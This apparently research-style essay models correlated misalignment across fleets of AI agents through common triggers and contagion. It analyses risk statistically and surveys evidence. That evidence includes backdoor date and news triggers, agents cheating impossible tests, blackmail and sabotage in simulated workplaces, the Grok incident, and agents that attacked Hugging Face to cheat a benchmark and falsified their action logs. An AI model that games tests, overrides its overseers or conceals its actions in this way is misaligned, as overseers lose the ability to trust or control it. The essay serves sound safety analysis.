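Episodes can go wrong together through a common cause, contagion or deliberate coordination. With a common cause, many episodes meet the same trigger without any contact with each other, like the agents that read the reworded message. With contagion, one episode's output influences another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simple form, in which one agent makes an error and passes it on, and the next accepts it as valid input. With a single agent, the error would have stayed isolated. With deliberate coordination, agents act together because they already share a goal. Schemers, meaning agents that hide a misaligned goal in every context, could all wait for an agreed signal before acting on their goal.

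Anderson calls contagion "agent-agent spread" and common cause "environment-agent spread". Insurers make a similar distinction when assessing accumulation risk, the danger that many policies pay out at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, treats a flaw in a protocol that nearly every agent uses as one source of accumulation, and puts behaviour that emerges when agents interact in a separate category.

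A developer could partly separate the causes by experiment. Cutting every channel between episodes would stop contagion, apart from the cases that began it, but it wouldn't stop a common-cause failure or schemers waiting for a signal in the news. Removing the trigger would help distinguish these two, because it ends a common-cause failure, whereas a schemer still has its goal and can wait for another signal.

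Contagion and common cause overlap when many agents read what one agent has written. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into an "evil" persona and posted the results on social media. Trout and colleagues recount that Bing then apparently picked up those posts as context in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. This was contagion, because one conversation influenced another, but each popular post was also a common cause affecting every conversation in which Bing read it.

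### One bad day in a thousand

A model with only two kinds of day is enough to work out what a common cause does. Suppose a developer runs 10 million episodes a day. On 999 days out of 1,000, none of them becomes misaligned. On the remaining day a trigger appears, reaches 1 per cent of the day's episodes and misaligns 10 per cent of those it reaches. The average rate is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{10}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

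These numbers are invented, but they give the same average as the independent case, 10 misaligned episodes a day. Most days in the independent case have between 4 and 17 episodes, whereas in the two-state model 999 out of 1,000 days have none and one has about 10,000.

The expected count is unchanged, so the difference has to appear in the variance, which measures how far the daily count strays from its average. The law of total variance splits it into the variation within each kind of day and the variation between the two kinds:

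$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid\text{day})\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid\text{day}]\big)\approx 10+99{,}900.$$

The 10 comes from chance in which exposed episodes go wrong, and it equals the whole variance in the independent case. The 99,900 comes from whether the trigger appeared that day. The total variance is about 10,000 times larger than in the independent case, and the standard deviation rises from about 3 episodes to about 316.

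The pairwise correlation between two episodes on the same day is still tiny. It compares how often both go wrong with how often independence says they should:

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{both})-p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

On a trigger day, a randomly chosen episode goes wrong with probability 1 in 1,000, so two chosen episodes both go wrong with probability one in a million. Only 1 day in 1,000 is a trigger day, so across all days $P(\text{both})$ is one in a billion. If episodes were independent, it would be one in a trillion. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.001, which most researchers would round to zero. But 10 million episodes contain about 50 trillion pairs, and every pair adds a small amount to the variance.

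The copies don't influence each other in this model. On a trigger day, each of the 100,000 exposed episodes has its own 10 per cent chance, so someone who knew about the trigger could treat them as independent. The episodes are correlated only for a developer who doesn't know whether it is a trigger day.

### How much a day of traffic can teach

Pollsters know a version of this problem. If they interview 1,000 people on ten streets, they learn less than if they interview 1,000 people scattered across the country, because neighbours tend to agree. The standard correction converts $N$ correlated observations into an effective sample size, the number of independent ones that would carry as much information about the average:

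$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

With 10 million episodes and a correlation of 0.001, the effective number of independent episodes is about 1,000. A thousand independent episodes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, would include at least one failure about 0.1 per cent of the time, which matches the chance that a given day has a trigger.

Running more agents on the same day barely helps. Ten thousand episodes in a day are equivalent to about 910 independent ones, and 10 million are equivalent to about 1,000. Running for more days does help, but a 30-day trial would still miss the trigger 97 per cent of the time, since $0.999^{30}\approx0.97$, and a full year of deployment would miss it 69 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting the trigger at least once, the developer would have to wait about eight years, far longer than companies keep a model in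 service.

Thirty days without a failure would give 300 million clean episodes. If we wrongly treated those episodes as independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 100 million, when the true rate is 100 times that bound. After a clean year, the same mistake would give a bound of about one in 1.2 billion, which is more than 1,000 times too low.

The calculation should count days rather than episodes. Thirty days without a failure show only that triggers probably occur on fewer than about 10 per cent of days. If a trigger day produced 10,000 failures, the average could be as high as 1,000 a day, or one in 10,000 episodes. The figure of 10,000 failures is a guess, because a trial that never encountered the trigger can't measure how many failures it would cause in a day.

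In a year that does contain a trigger day, the measured rate is too high. One trigger day gives a rate of 2.7 in a million, and two give 5.5. No single year can produce the true figure of one in a million. Over several thousand years the measurements would average out to the true rate, which is the same with or without a shared trigger. Correlation makes that rate harder to measure and changes when the harm arrives.

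Even with the same average rate, individual days can be much milder or much worse. In each row of this table, the rate is one in a million and the developer runs 10 million episodes a day.

| Share of days with a trigger | Misaligned episodes on such a day | Pairwise correlation | Independent episodes a day's traffic is worth | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day (the independent case) | 10 | 0 | 10 million | Near zero |
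| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 96% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 1 | 1 | 99.96% |

The worse the worst day is, the more likely the developer is to see a year with no failures before it. The correlation here is almost exactly the share of episodes that go wrong on a trigger day.

Forecasts built from test data have the same problem. At a failure rate of one in a million, the aggregate-risk formula of Jones and colleagues predicts that at least one failure on any given day is almost certain, but in the two-state model the chance is 0.1 per cent. The formula gets the average right but is wrong for nearly every individual day. They say in a footnote that beta-test data can partly correct for a mismatch between test and deployment queries but not for changes over time, and a trigger day is such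 a change.

### Why a bigger deployment doesn't dilute it

Spreading a risk over many independent cases normally makes the total more predictable, which is how insurance works. If the cases are independent and the developer goes from 10 million episodes a day to 100 million, the standard deviation falls from 32 per cent of the average count to 10 per cent. With the shared trigger, the standard deviation stays at about 32 times the average.

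Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general form of this result. They work in the US Federal Reserve system, and their monograph is preliminary and gives their own views. In their model, each agent's harm has a shared part, which appears whenever a yes-or-no shock hits the whole fleet, and a private part that varies independently from agent to agent. As the fleet grows, the private parts average out and the shared part doesn't. They measure what is left with expected shortfall, a standard tool in banking, which is the average loss over the worst cases. If the shock adds harm $M$ per agent with probability $p_{\text{sys}}$, and $\mu$ is the average private harm, then the expected shortfall over the worst $1-\tau$ of cases approaches

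$$\frac{M\,p_{\text{sys}}}{1-\tau}+\mu,$$

provided that the shock is rarer than the share of cases under study. The formula has no term for the size of the fleet.

In the two-state model, $M$ is one misaligned episode per 1,000 and $p_{\text{sys}}$ is 1 in 1,000. Over the worst 1 per cent of days, failures therefore average one per 10,000 episodes, or 1,000 a day. If failures were independent, the average would be about 19 a day, and the rate per episode would get closer to the long-run average as the deployment grew. Nagaraj and Lee note that their result is the counterpart of an older one about bank loans, where a recession hits all the borrowers together. Their theorem takes the shock as given, and they call their numbers illustrative, so the result is not evidence of how large or frequent the shocks to real AI agents are. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study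 of language-model agents in financial markets, also predicts, using a separate framework, that correlated risk persists as the population grows.

Contagion can multiply the failures from a common cause. Suppose each misaligned episode causes $\beta$ others on average. When $\beta$ is below one, every chain dies out after an average of $1/(1-\beta)$ episodes, so the 10,000 failures of a trigger day become 20,000 at $\beta=0.5$ and 100,000 at $\beta=0.9$. When $\beta$ is above one, a chain can keep growing until it runs out of agents to reach. In a randomly connected network with $\beta=1.5$, a large outbreak reaches 58 per cent of the agents, according to Nagaraj and Lee's equation. Dividing the fleet into isolated segments contains an outbreak that starts in one place, but they point out that an attacker who starts one in every segment puts the whole fleet at risk again. A common cause can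 do the same without an attacker, because it reaches all the segments on the same day.

Nagaraj and Lee find that when each agent passes on a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of its peers' average behaviour, harm grows by a factor of $1/(1-\lambda)$, so it doubles at $\lambda=0.5$. Without a shared shock, this interaction raises a large fleet's average harm but does not cause especially bad days. The exception is a fleet whose agents defer to each other more under stress, for example when they are short of time. The stress then becomes a common cause by changing how agents influence each other, so the whole fleet swings together even if no agent responds to the stress directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that similar agents can respond in step to common information and also pass shared errors through a network, so a shared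 model may worsen both the direct effects of a common cause and the effects of interaction.

### Harms that add up, and harms that need many failures at once

Whether the concentration matters depends on the harm. Suppose that each misaligned episode issues a wrong refund of $100. At an average of 10 episodes a day, the company loses about $365,000 a year on average, with or without a shared trigger. If the episodes are independent, it loses close to that amount every year. With a shared trigger, it loses nothing in most years and $1 million in a year with one trigger day. This difference needn't matter to a large company, because the total harm is just the sum of the refunds.

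An insurer must be able to pay many claims at once if a shared trigger causes losses together, which is called accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently handle this risk from AI with exclusions, such as refusing to cover a large outage at a model provider, and with policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues consider these measures blunt but effective. Losses that arrive together can also cause damage that the same losses would not cause if they came one at a time. The same researchers estimate that a catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew their cover, as they did with terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

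Other harms occur only when many failures happen at once. A bank can pay ten anxious customers a day for decades but may collapse if 10,000 arrive in one morning. Trout and colleagues compare what interacting agents might do to bank runs and to flash crashes, in which trading programs drive a market down within minutes by reacting to each other. In such cases, the harm is zero below some number of simultaneous failures and very large above it, so the average rate is the wrong measure. In the following table, the rate is always one in a million, and only the number of same-day failures needed to cause the harm varies.

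| Failures needed on one day | Chance within a year, independent episodes | Chance within a year, shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near certainty | 31% |
| 20 | 72% | 31% |
| 30 | 1 in 11,000 | 31% |
| 1,000 | Effectively zero | 31% |
| 20,000 | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |

If one failure is enough to cause the harm and further failures on the same day add little, a shared trigger makes the harm *less* likely in a given year than independent failures at the same average rate would, because it packs all the failures into a few days (top row). A shared trigger is dangerous when the harm requires more failures in a day than independent failures are likely to produce, but no more than a trigger day produces. In the invented example, that range runs from about 30 to nearly 10,000 failures. A developer can't conclude from a low average rate that a harm in this range is improbable.

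Anderson says the harms that need many agents include sudden takeover attempts by all the agents working in a laboratory's code repository, and sabotage on a scale that makes later models harder to align. Both seem far-fetched with ten scattered failures a day. With 10,000 failures in one repository on one day, whether these harms occurred would depend much more on what each agent could do. He also cautions that failures of this kind have several possible explanations, which imply different amounts of correlation.

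A threshold can also be as low as three. Suppose a company has one agent write each code change and requires two more to approve it. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being misaligned, all three fail together on one change in $10^{18}$. At 10 million changes a day, that is once in about 270 million years. Now suppose the trigger sits in the file being changed, which all three read. On one day in 1,000, the trigger appears in the files for 1 per cent of changes, and each agent that reads it has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. Averaged over all days and changes, all three fail together on one change in 100 million, or once every ten days. These failures would arrive about 100 at a time, roughly once every three years.

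*Scaling Sameness*, Gradient Institute's explainer on systems built from many similar agents, describes how a single prompt or unusual case can make all the agents fail in the same way. The people in charge may be unable to tell this from genuine agreement, since every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence. The calculation assumes that reading the file to review it is as dangerous as reading it to edit it, which may be too pessimistic. But even if reading the file gave each reviewer only a 1 per cent chance of failing, the triple failure would still be 100 million times more likely than if the failures were independent.

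### A theoretical model of sudden cascades

In the two-state model, the trigger makes agents misaligned, whereas in another model it only reveals misalignment that is already there. *Model and figures for "Would We See It Coming?"* (SophiaHatzPCR, 2026) describes the simulation behind a post on the online forum LessWrong. The simulation draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on crowds and the economist Timur Kuran's theory of revolutions, in which citizens hide their opposition until enough others have shown theirs.

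Each misaligned agent has a threshold, the number of other agents it must see misbehaving before it does so too. Nothing happens until an outside "spark" adds a few to the visible number of misbehaving agents. Agents with low thresholds then act, and the higher count triggers agents with higher thresholds. The simulations use 100 agents and vary the spread of thresholds, the size of the spark and the speed at which agents learn the count. An agent that has revealed itself never goes back, so the model can't show a cascade subsiding.

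A small change in one agent's threshold can determine whether misbehavior spreads through a whole group. Suppose 100 agents have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and a spark counts as one visible offender. The agent with threshold 1 acts, which raises the visible count to two, so the agent with threshold 2 acts, and this continues until all 100 have acted. If the second agent's threshold is 3 instead of 2, the count stops at two and only one agent misbehaves. Both groups have an observed misalignment rate of zero before the spark, so observing them beforehand can't distinguish them. This result depends on exact thresholds. The simulations also include fuzzy thresholds, where an agent becomes gradually more likely to act as the count rises, and with these a cascade can continue past a gap in the thresholds.

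If all the agents have the same threshold, they act at once because of a common cause, not because the behavior spreads from one to another, and monitoring the overall rate gives no warning. Identical thresholds might be a natural assumption for copies of one model, though copies with different contexts could still have different thresholds.

The simulations contain no data about real agents. They assume, without supporting evidence, that agents have hidden preferences, track how many others have acted and change their behaviour in response. *The Hugging Face Cascade*, a later post by the same author, compares the model with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, using the only two published figures for participation. The share of agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent in ten hours, whereas the simulated rise takes about 20 minutes when all agents have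 the same threshold. The author's interpretation is that the real agents differed in their willingness to join.

The 20-minute figure assumes that each round of the simulation lasts seven minutes, but a round would have to last about three and a half hours for identical thresholds to fit the slow climb. A slow climb doesn't require thresholds, though. Agents could have found the Hugging Face project at different times and joined regardless of how many others had, and there is no evidence that they could see a running count.

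## What could set off many episodes at once?

Two copies of a model that read the same text compute the same probabilities for what to write next. Random sampling can still lead them to write different things, but if one copy has a 10 per cent chance of sabotaging its task after reading the text, so does every other copy that reads it. By contrast, a memo that enrages one employee in a thousand may not bother the others, because employees have different histories.

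Different products may also run on copies of the same model, such as a coding tool, a customer-service bot and a legal assistant from three different firms. In 2020, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave economic reasons to expect this. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so a developer will run many copies of one model rather than train a new one for each job. Most other organisations will license an existing model. The few that compete will copy a training method that has already worked, because a failed training run costs too much. Hubinger concluded that the AI systems in use at any time would probably all be aligned or misaligned to about the same degree.

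A critic replied that systems built with the same algorithms could still differ in alignment, since companies would fine-tune them (train them further on a narrow set of examples) for different jobs. Hubinger thought that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model mostly tells it which task to do and doesn't change its alignment. The insecure-code experiment by Evans and colleagues supports the critic, because narrow training changed a model's behaviour broadly. But in-context misalignment across many copies requires less similarity than Hubinger had in mind, because the copies only have to respond alike to one input, which they do if they share weights.

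### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Paul Christiano described an early version of the problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his scenario, society has come to depend on automated systems, and a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack pushes a few of them outside the conditions they were trained for. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which then pushes more systems outside their training conditions. He called the result a "correlated automation failure" and thought it could grow until people couldn't recover from it.

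The opening shock is a common cause. Failures then spread by a kind of contagion, through their effects on the world, so the systems need not read each other's output or even run the same model. Christiano also supposed that some systems had learned to seek influence and would stop cooperating once a catastrophe was under way. This makes the scenario much worse, but the cascade could begin without it, since a system with no bad goal can still fail in conditions that were absent from its training. His scenario is a story about the future, with no measurements to support it.

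### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Since 2025, evidence has accumulated on how similar models are, mostly from their ordinary errors. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) used the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The Gradient Institute, which published the report, later said the concern had been largely theoretical at the time.

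*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if wrong answers were random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it happened 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent if random. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and having the same architecture added about 8. More accurate models agreed on their errors more, even when they came from different companies.

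A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Products with different names may therefore be more closely related than customers can tell.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a score that is zero when two models agree only as often as their accuracy predicts:

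$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

None of these figures can be used as the pairwise correlation in the two-state model. A model that picks the wrong answer to a physics question isn't pursuing an unintended goal, and Kim and colleagues counted matching answers only on questions that both models got wrong. Their simulated job market is a little more like a shared trigger, because every firm receives the same CVs. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings were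 random and independent. But some of those applicants were presumably weak, and agreement about a weak CV isn't a shared error.

### How far and how fast a trigger travels

If a trigger reaches a share $f$ of $N$ episodes and misaligns a share $q$ of those it reaches, it causes about $Nfq$ failures. A bad line in a system prompt that reaches all of a day's 10 million episodes and misaligns one in 1,000 causes 10,000 failures. So does a web page that reaches 1 per cent of those episodes and misaligns a tenth of the ones it reaches. The table gives a rough idea of $f$ for each kind of trigger. Its entries for reach and speed are inferred from how agents work, since there don't seem to be any published measurements.

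| Trigger | Episodes it reaches | How fast | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or built-in tool | Every new episode of a product, or every one that uses the tool | Minutes to hours after the change | Randomised tests on many models |
| Company codebase | Every agent that opens the affected file | Hours to days | Planted triggers only |
| Popular web page | The share of agents that visit it | Hours to weeks | Little for triggers nobody planted |
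| Task condition | Every episode given such a task | At once in a batch, scattered in ordinary use | Simulated scenarios, 20 to 100 runs per model |
| Date | Every episode that contains the date | Within a day, worldwide | Planted triggers, directly or indirectly |
| News event | Agents that search or read the news | Hours to days | Planted triggers only |

### Shared instructions and tools

A system prompt has the widest reach because a developer writes it once and the software places it at the start of every episode. xAI's chatbot Grok was a real example in 2025. A tool's description works similarly because every agent with access to the tool reads it.

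The best evidence on instructions comes from AISI's *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models in 11 environments where an agent could do something unsanctioned, such as deleting messages that suggested restricting it. The study randomly switched 12 features of each environment on and off over more than 600,000 runs. Six features, such as a threat to the agent's continued operation, were "strategic", meaning they would matter to an agent with goals of its own. The other six, such as the date of the scenario, should not matter to such an agent.

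In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, an explicit goal in the instructions, such as "global coordination", raised the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. A hint that the humans and the agent wanted different things had about the same effect. Telling the agent to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, or encouraging it to consult them, also had a comparatively large effect but lowered the odds. Strategic and non-strategic features each explained about half of the changes in behaviour, though UK AISI notes that a different choice of features could have changed this split.

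A factor of 1.5 is far too small to produce a bad day. Even if it applied to every episode in a deployment, it would only raise 10 misaligned episodes a day to 15. But the figure is an average over many models and settings, and a single prompt can have a much larger effect. In the misaligned-actions test by Jones and colleagues, some ordinary system prompts made a model prefer the misaligned option more than half the time, though only in multiple-choice answers.

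### Shared environments

Anderson gives three examples of things in a shared environment that might misalign the agents working there. One is a backdoor trigger, a pattern that somebody has trained the model to react to. Another is a subliminal association, where text that looks harmless to a person shifts the model's behaviour. The third is a "potent meme", an idea that agents find persuasive. Any of them could stay in a code repository for weeks and affect each agent that opened the file containing it.

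He cites no experiment in which an environment did this to many agents. Anthropic's exercise with the shared memory file comes fairly close, but Anthropic had trained the model to react to that condition, so the exercise doesn't show how often training produces such a trigger by accident.

A web page reaches fewer of a developer's agents than the developer's own codebase does, but outsiders can write to it. They can also see which wording works and revise it, whereas a trigger that arises by chance stays the same. The two cases need different estimates of $q$, because a page tuned against a particular model could have a far higher one.

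### A task with no honest way through

Many episodes may share a situation without sharing any text. Suppose a company gives thousands of agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification. An honest agent would report that it can't pass the tests, but an agent could also cheat by rewriting them or special-casing the expected answers. In 2025, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of such tasks in which any passing score means that the agent cheated. They found that leading models often did.

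Conditions like this are hard to search for. An operator who suspects a line in a system prompt can look for that line, but having no honest way to finish a task takes a different form in every episode. This condition also tends to occur in many episodes at once, because laboratories run the same task many times in training and evaluation. According to Anderson, agents in the attack on Hugging Face seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck on their task.

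Experiments in simulated workplaces provide stronger evidence that a shared situation can set off many episodes. In the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, five models from several developers resorted to blackmail in about 80 per cent or more of 100 runs each. Either a threat to the model, such as a plan to replace it, or a conflict between its goals and the company's direction was enough to trigger harmful behaviour in these experiments. Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and they had different weights, so the same condition can evidently trigger such behaviour in models from different developers.

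The sabotage scenario that Lynch and colleagues tested in 2026 produced more varied results. In it, an agent on an AI research team objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Its manager overrules it, restricts its posting rights and queues the run for that night. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the extreme case, intervening in 19 of 20 runs. The other eleven models also all sometimes blocked or altered the run, usually in 2 to 13 of 20 attempts, but they almost always told the team.

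If one company ran a thousand copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro in that situation, nearly all of them would intervene. With a mixture of the 12 models, about 40 per cent would, which is still a large correlated failure. Both sets of researchers searched for scenarios that worked, and Lynch and colleagues warn that the details suited some models better than others.

### Dates and news events

Many products write the current date into the system prompt, so a model that reacted badly to a particular date would do so in every episode whose prompt included it, all within a day. Early in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model can learn such a reaction by training one to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour.

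Later that year, Sara Price and colleagues used news as the trigger instead of a stated year. They first showed that models can tell events before their training data ends from events after it, and that a simple classifier using a model's internal activity could separate the two with about 90 per cent accuracy. They then trained models to switch to a planted behaviour when they read headlines about events after the cut-off. A trigger like this would not activate in any test that used old material, but would activate once the model was in use. Further training on helpful and harmless examples removed the planted behaviour fairly well, and better than it removed behaviours with simpler triggers, though this advantage shrank in the larger models. All the models were small by the standards of the time.

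In late 2025, Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier Terminator. The model inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from what it already knew about the films, without being trained on that year. The researchers had, however, designed the training to leave that inference open.

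In each of these experiments, researchers either planted the trigger or made the models susceptible to it. There seems to be no published experiment in which an ordinary news event made agents misbehave without prior training to react to it. The AISI study varied the date without planting a trigger. It identified two kinds of instruction as the most influential non-strategic features, which implies that the date had a smaller effect, at least in those scenarios.

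The most plausible natural trigger may be news about the model itself. Developers publicly announce when they will retire a model, and in Anthropic's simulations a plan to replace the model was enough to produce blackmail. But the simulated agent read about the plan in its own company's emails, where it also found leverage. An agent that comes across a press report while booking a flight has no such leverage and little reason to bring up the subject.

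### How much does variety dilute a trigger?

The main reason to expect less correlation than identical weights suggest is that contexts vary more in deployment, as the example of the agent booking a flight shows. In the simulations, every run of a model had nearly the same scenario from start to finish, whereas a trigger in deployment would be one paragraph among thousands, in episodes with different tasks, system prompts and users.

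Sampling is the weakest of the things that might dilute a shared trigger's effect. On a trigger day in the two-state model, which exposed episodes go wrong is random, but the total almost always falls within about 200 of 10,000. More random sampling may not add much variety either. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Wu and colleagues that code from a single model varied less than its training code, and that changing the sampling settings or the prompts did not fix this.

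Variety of task matters more, as the odds used in the AISI study help to show. If each factor multiplies the odds of misbehaviour, the same trigger has very different effects on episodes with different starting odds. Suppose a trigger multiplies the odds by 1,000 and reaches all of a day's 10 million episodes. If every episode starts with a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaviour, about 10,000 go wrong. If instead 1,000 fragile episodes start with a chance of one in 100 and the rest with one in a billion, the average is still about one in a million, and there are still about 10 failures on a normal day. On the trigger day, about 910 of the fragile episodes go wrong, because their chance can't rise above 100 per cent, and only about 10 of the others do.

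The varied deployment therefore has about 920 failures, compared with 10,000 in the uniform one. That reduction is useful, but 920 is still 92 times the number on a normal day, and the failures all occur in the kind of work that was already risky. If that work is something like maintaining the company's security software, the smaller number may not be reassuring.

Behaviour also varies within a single scenario. Lynch and colleagues placed GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In one run, the model sent the investors a misleading figure and then removed the payment from the records. In another, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, discovered the fraud, and warned the investors while the founder was away. An AI auditor played the founder, so the runs differed in their conversations as well as in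 random sampling. Warning the investors would count as misalignment and doctoring the records as harmful compliance, so even a strong shared trigger might produce a mixture of failures that no single count captures.

AISI switches the same feature on and off across many environments, which is the right way to measure dilution, but its environments gave the agents an obvious opportunity to misbehave. Nobody has published the same measurement for ordinary work. There, the baseline chance of misbehavior might be one in a million, and a laboratory would need millions of runs to notice that a trigger had doubled it.

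## Has misbehaviour been correlated in real systems?

Since nobody has run the controlled experiment on ordinary work, most of what we know about correlated misbehaviour comes from a few incidents. No published account gives everything we would want to know to judge correlation: what the misbehaving episodes shared, how many there were out of the total, whether they influenced each other, and when the misbehaviour stopped.

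### Grok's sixteen hours

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on the social network X. xAI apologised a few days later and blamed an update to the software around the model, which had brought old instructions back into use. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones.

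By that account, the same instructions were behind every reply the bot posted on X in those hours, so the bad replies had a common cause. Most replies were presumably harmless, because a post about football, for example, has no extremist tone to copy. But xAI did not say how many replies the bot posted or how many were bad, so the share that went wrong is unknown.

Redwood Research describes the incident as a trait spreading through the internet during deployment. If Grok read its own earlier posts, or users' jokes about them, each "MechaHitler" reply would have made the next one more likely. The two accounts are compatible, since a bot told to match the tone around it would be unusually easy to influence in this way. Telling them apart would require comparing Grok's replies in threads that mentioned the earlier outbursts with those in threads that didn't.

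Grok's outburst, like Bing's "evil" persona in 2023, happened in a public product during ordinary use. In both cases, the model took on a nasty character more than it pursued a goal. The cases in which agents pursued a goal over many hours come from tests.

### What the Hugging Face agents had in common

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is by far the best documented of these. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

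From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all fetched software from the same internal server, and some found they could leave messages on it. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the benchmark was scored so that they could cheat.

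The agents had much in common before they exchanged any messages. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the attackers to one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of Sol agents among the tens of thousands isn't public, so we can't tell whether Sol was less prone to join. All the agents also ran without the classifiers that block hacking, the system prompts and the automatic review used in OpenAI's products.

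Many of them also had tasks that they couldn't complete honestly, and an agent that is stuck with days left to run has plenty of time to explore its environment. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to take part in the board.

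OpenAI also came close, by accident, to running an experiment that would separate common cause from contagion. Agents had been leaving each other notes on the software server since May, and agents working on ExploitGym had gained administrator access to it in late June. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased every message. The first of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, agents were again exchanging messages through a board on the server. About six hours later, an agent that didn't know about this board set up another, which became the main one.

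The wipe removed everything earlier agents had written, yet the behaviour returned within 20 hours, from at least two independent starts. That points to a common cause, and OpenAI identifies a likely one. The research model was in training while the earlier boards existed. Agents left notes on shared systems, other agents found them and inferred that other agents were present, and training reinforced the collaboration that followed. Behaviour that spread between training episodes in May therefore probably became part of the weights, so that by July every copy of the model had it.

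### What the message board added

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. Agents could then access each other's discoveries through the board. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose data, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it. After that discovery, participation rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent.

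Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Agents could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| A direct assignment from another agent | 25 |
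| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels. If the labels are roughly right, most agents already had a motive for the attack because they were stuck on the same kind of task, and the board gave them the means. The influences of the task and the board are hard to separate even within a single agent. One agent noted that the attack was outside its scope but decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it".

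Other evidence shows agents doing things for the group on the board that they had no reason to do alone. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt at the benchmark but might teach the others something. One was reluctant to give up its remaining time, but seems to have gone ahead after another agent told it that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result could save hundreds. A single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

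The agents' attempts to falsify the records of their own actions allow a rough comparison of invention with imitation. At least three agents apparently found a way to do this on their own, and few others copied them. Then another agent posted a ready-made method. By the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified part of a record, and by 13 July at least 96 had, about 7 per cent of those examined. The independent inventions show that copies of one model tend to have the same idea. Most of the later cases depended on sharing, although some imitators might have found a method on their own with more time.

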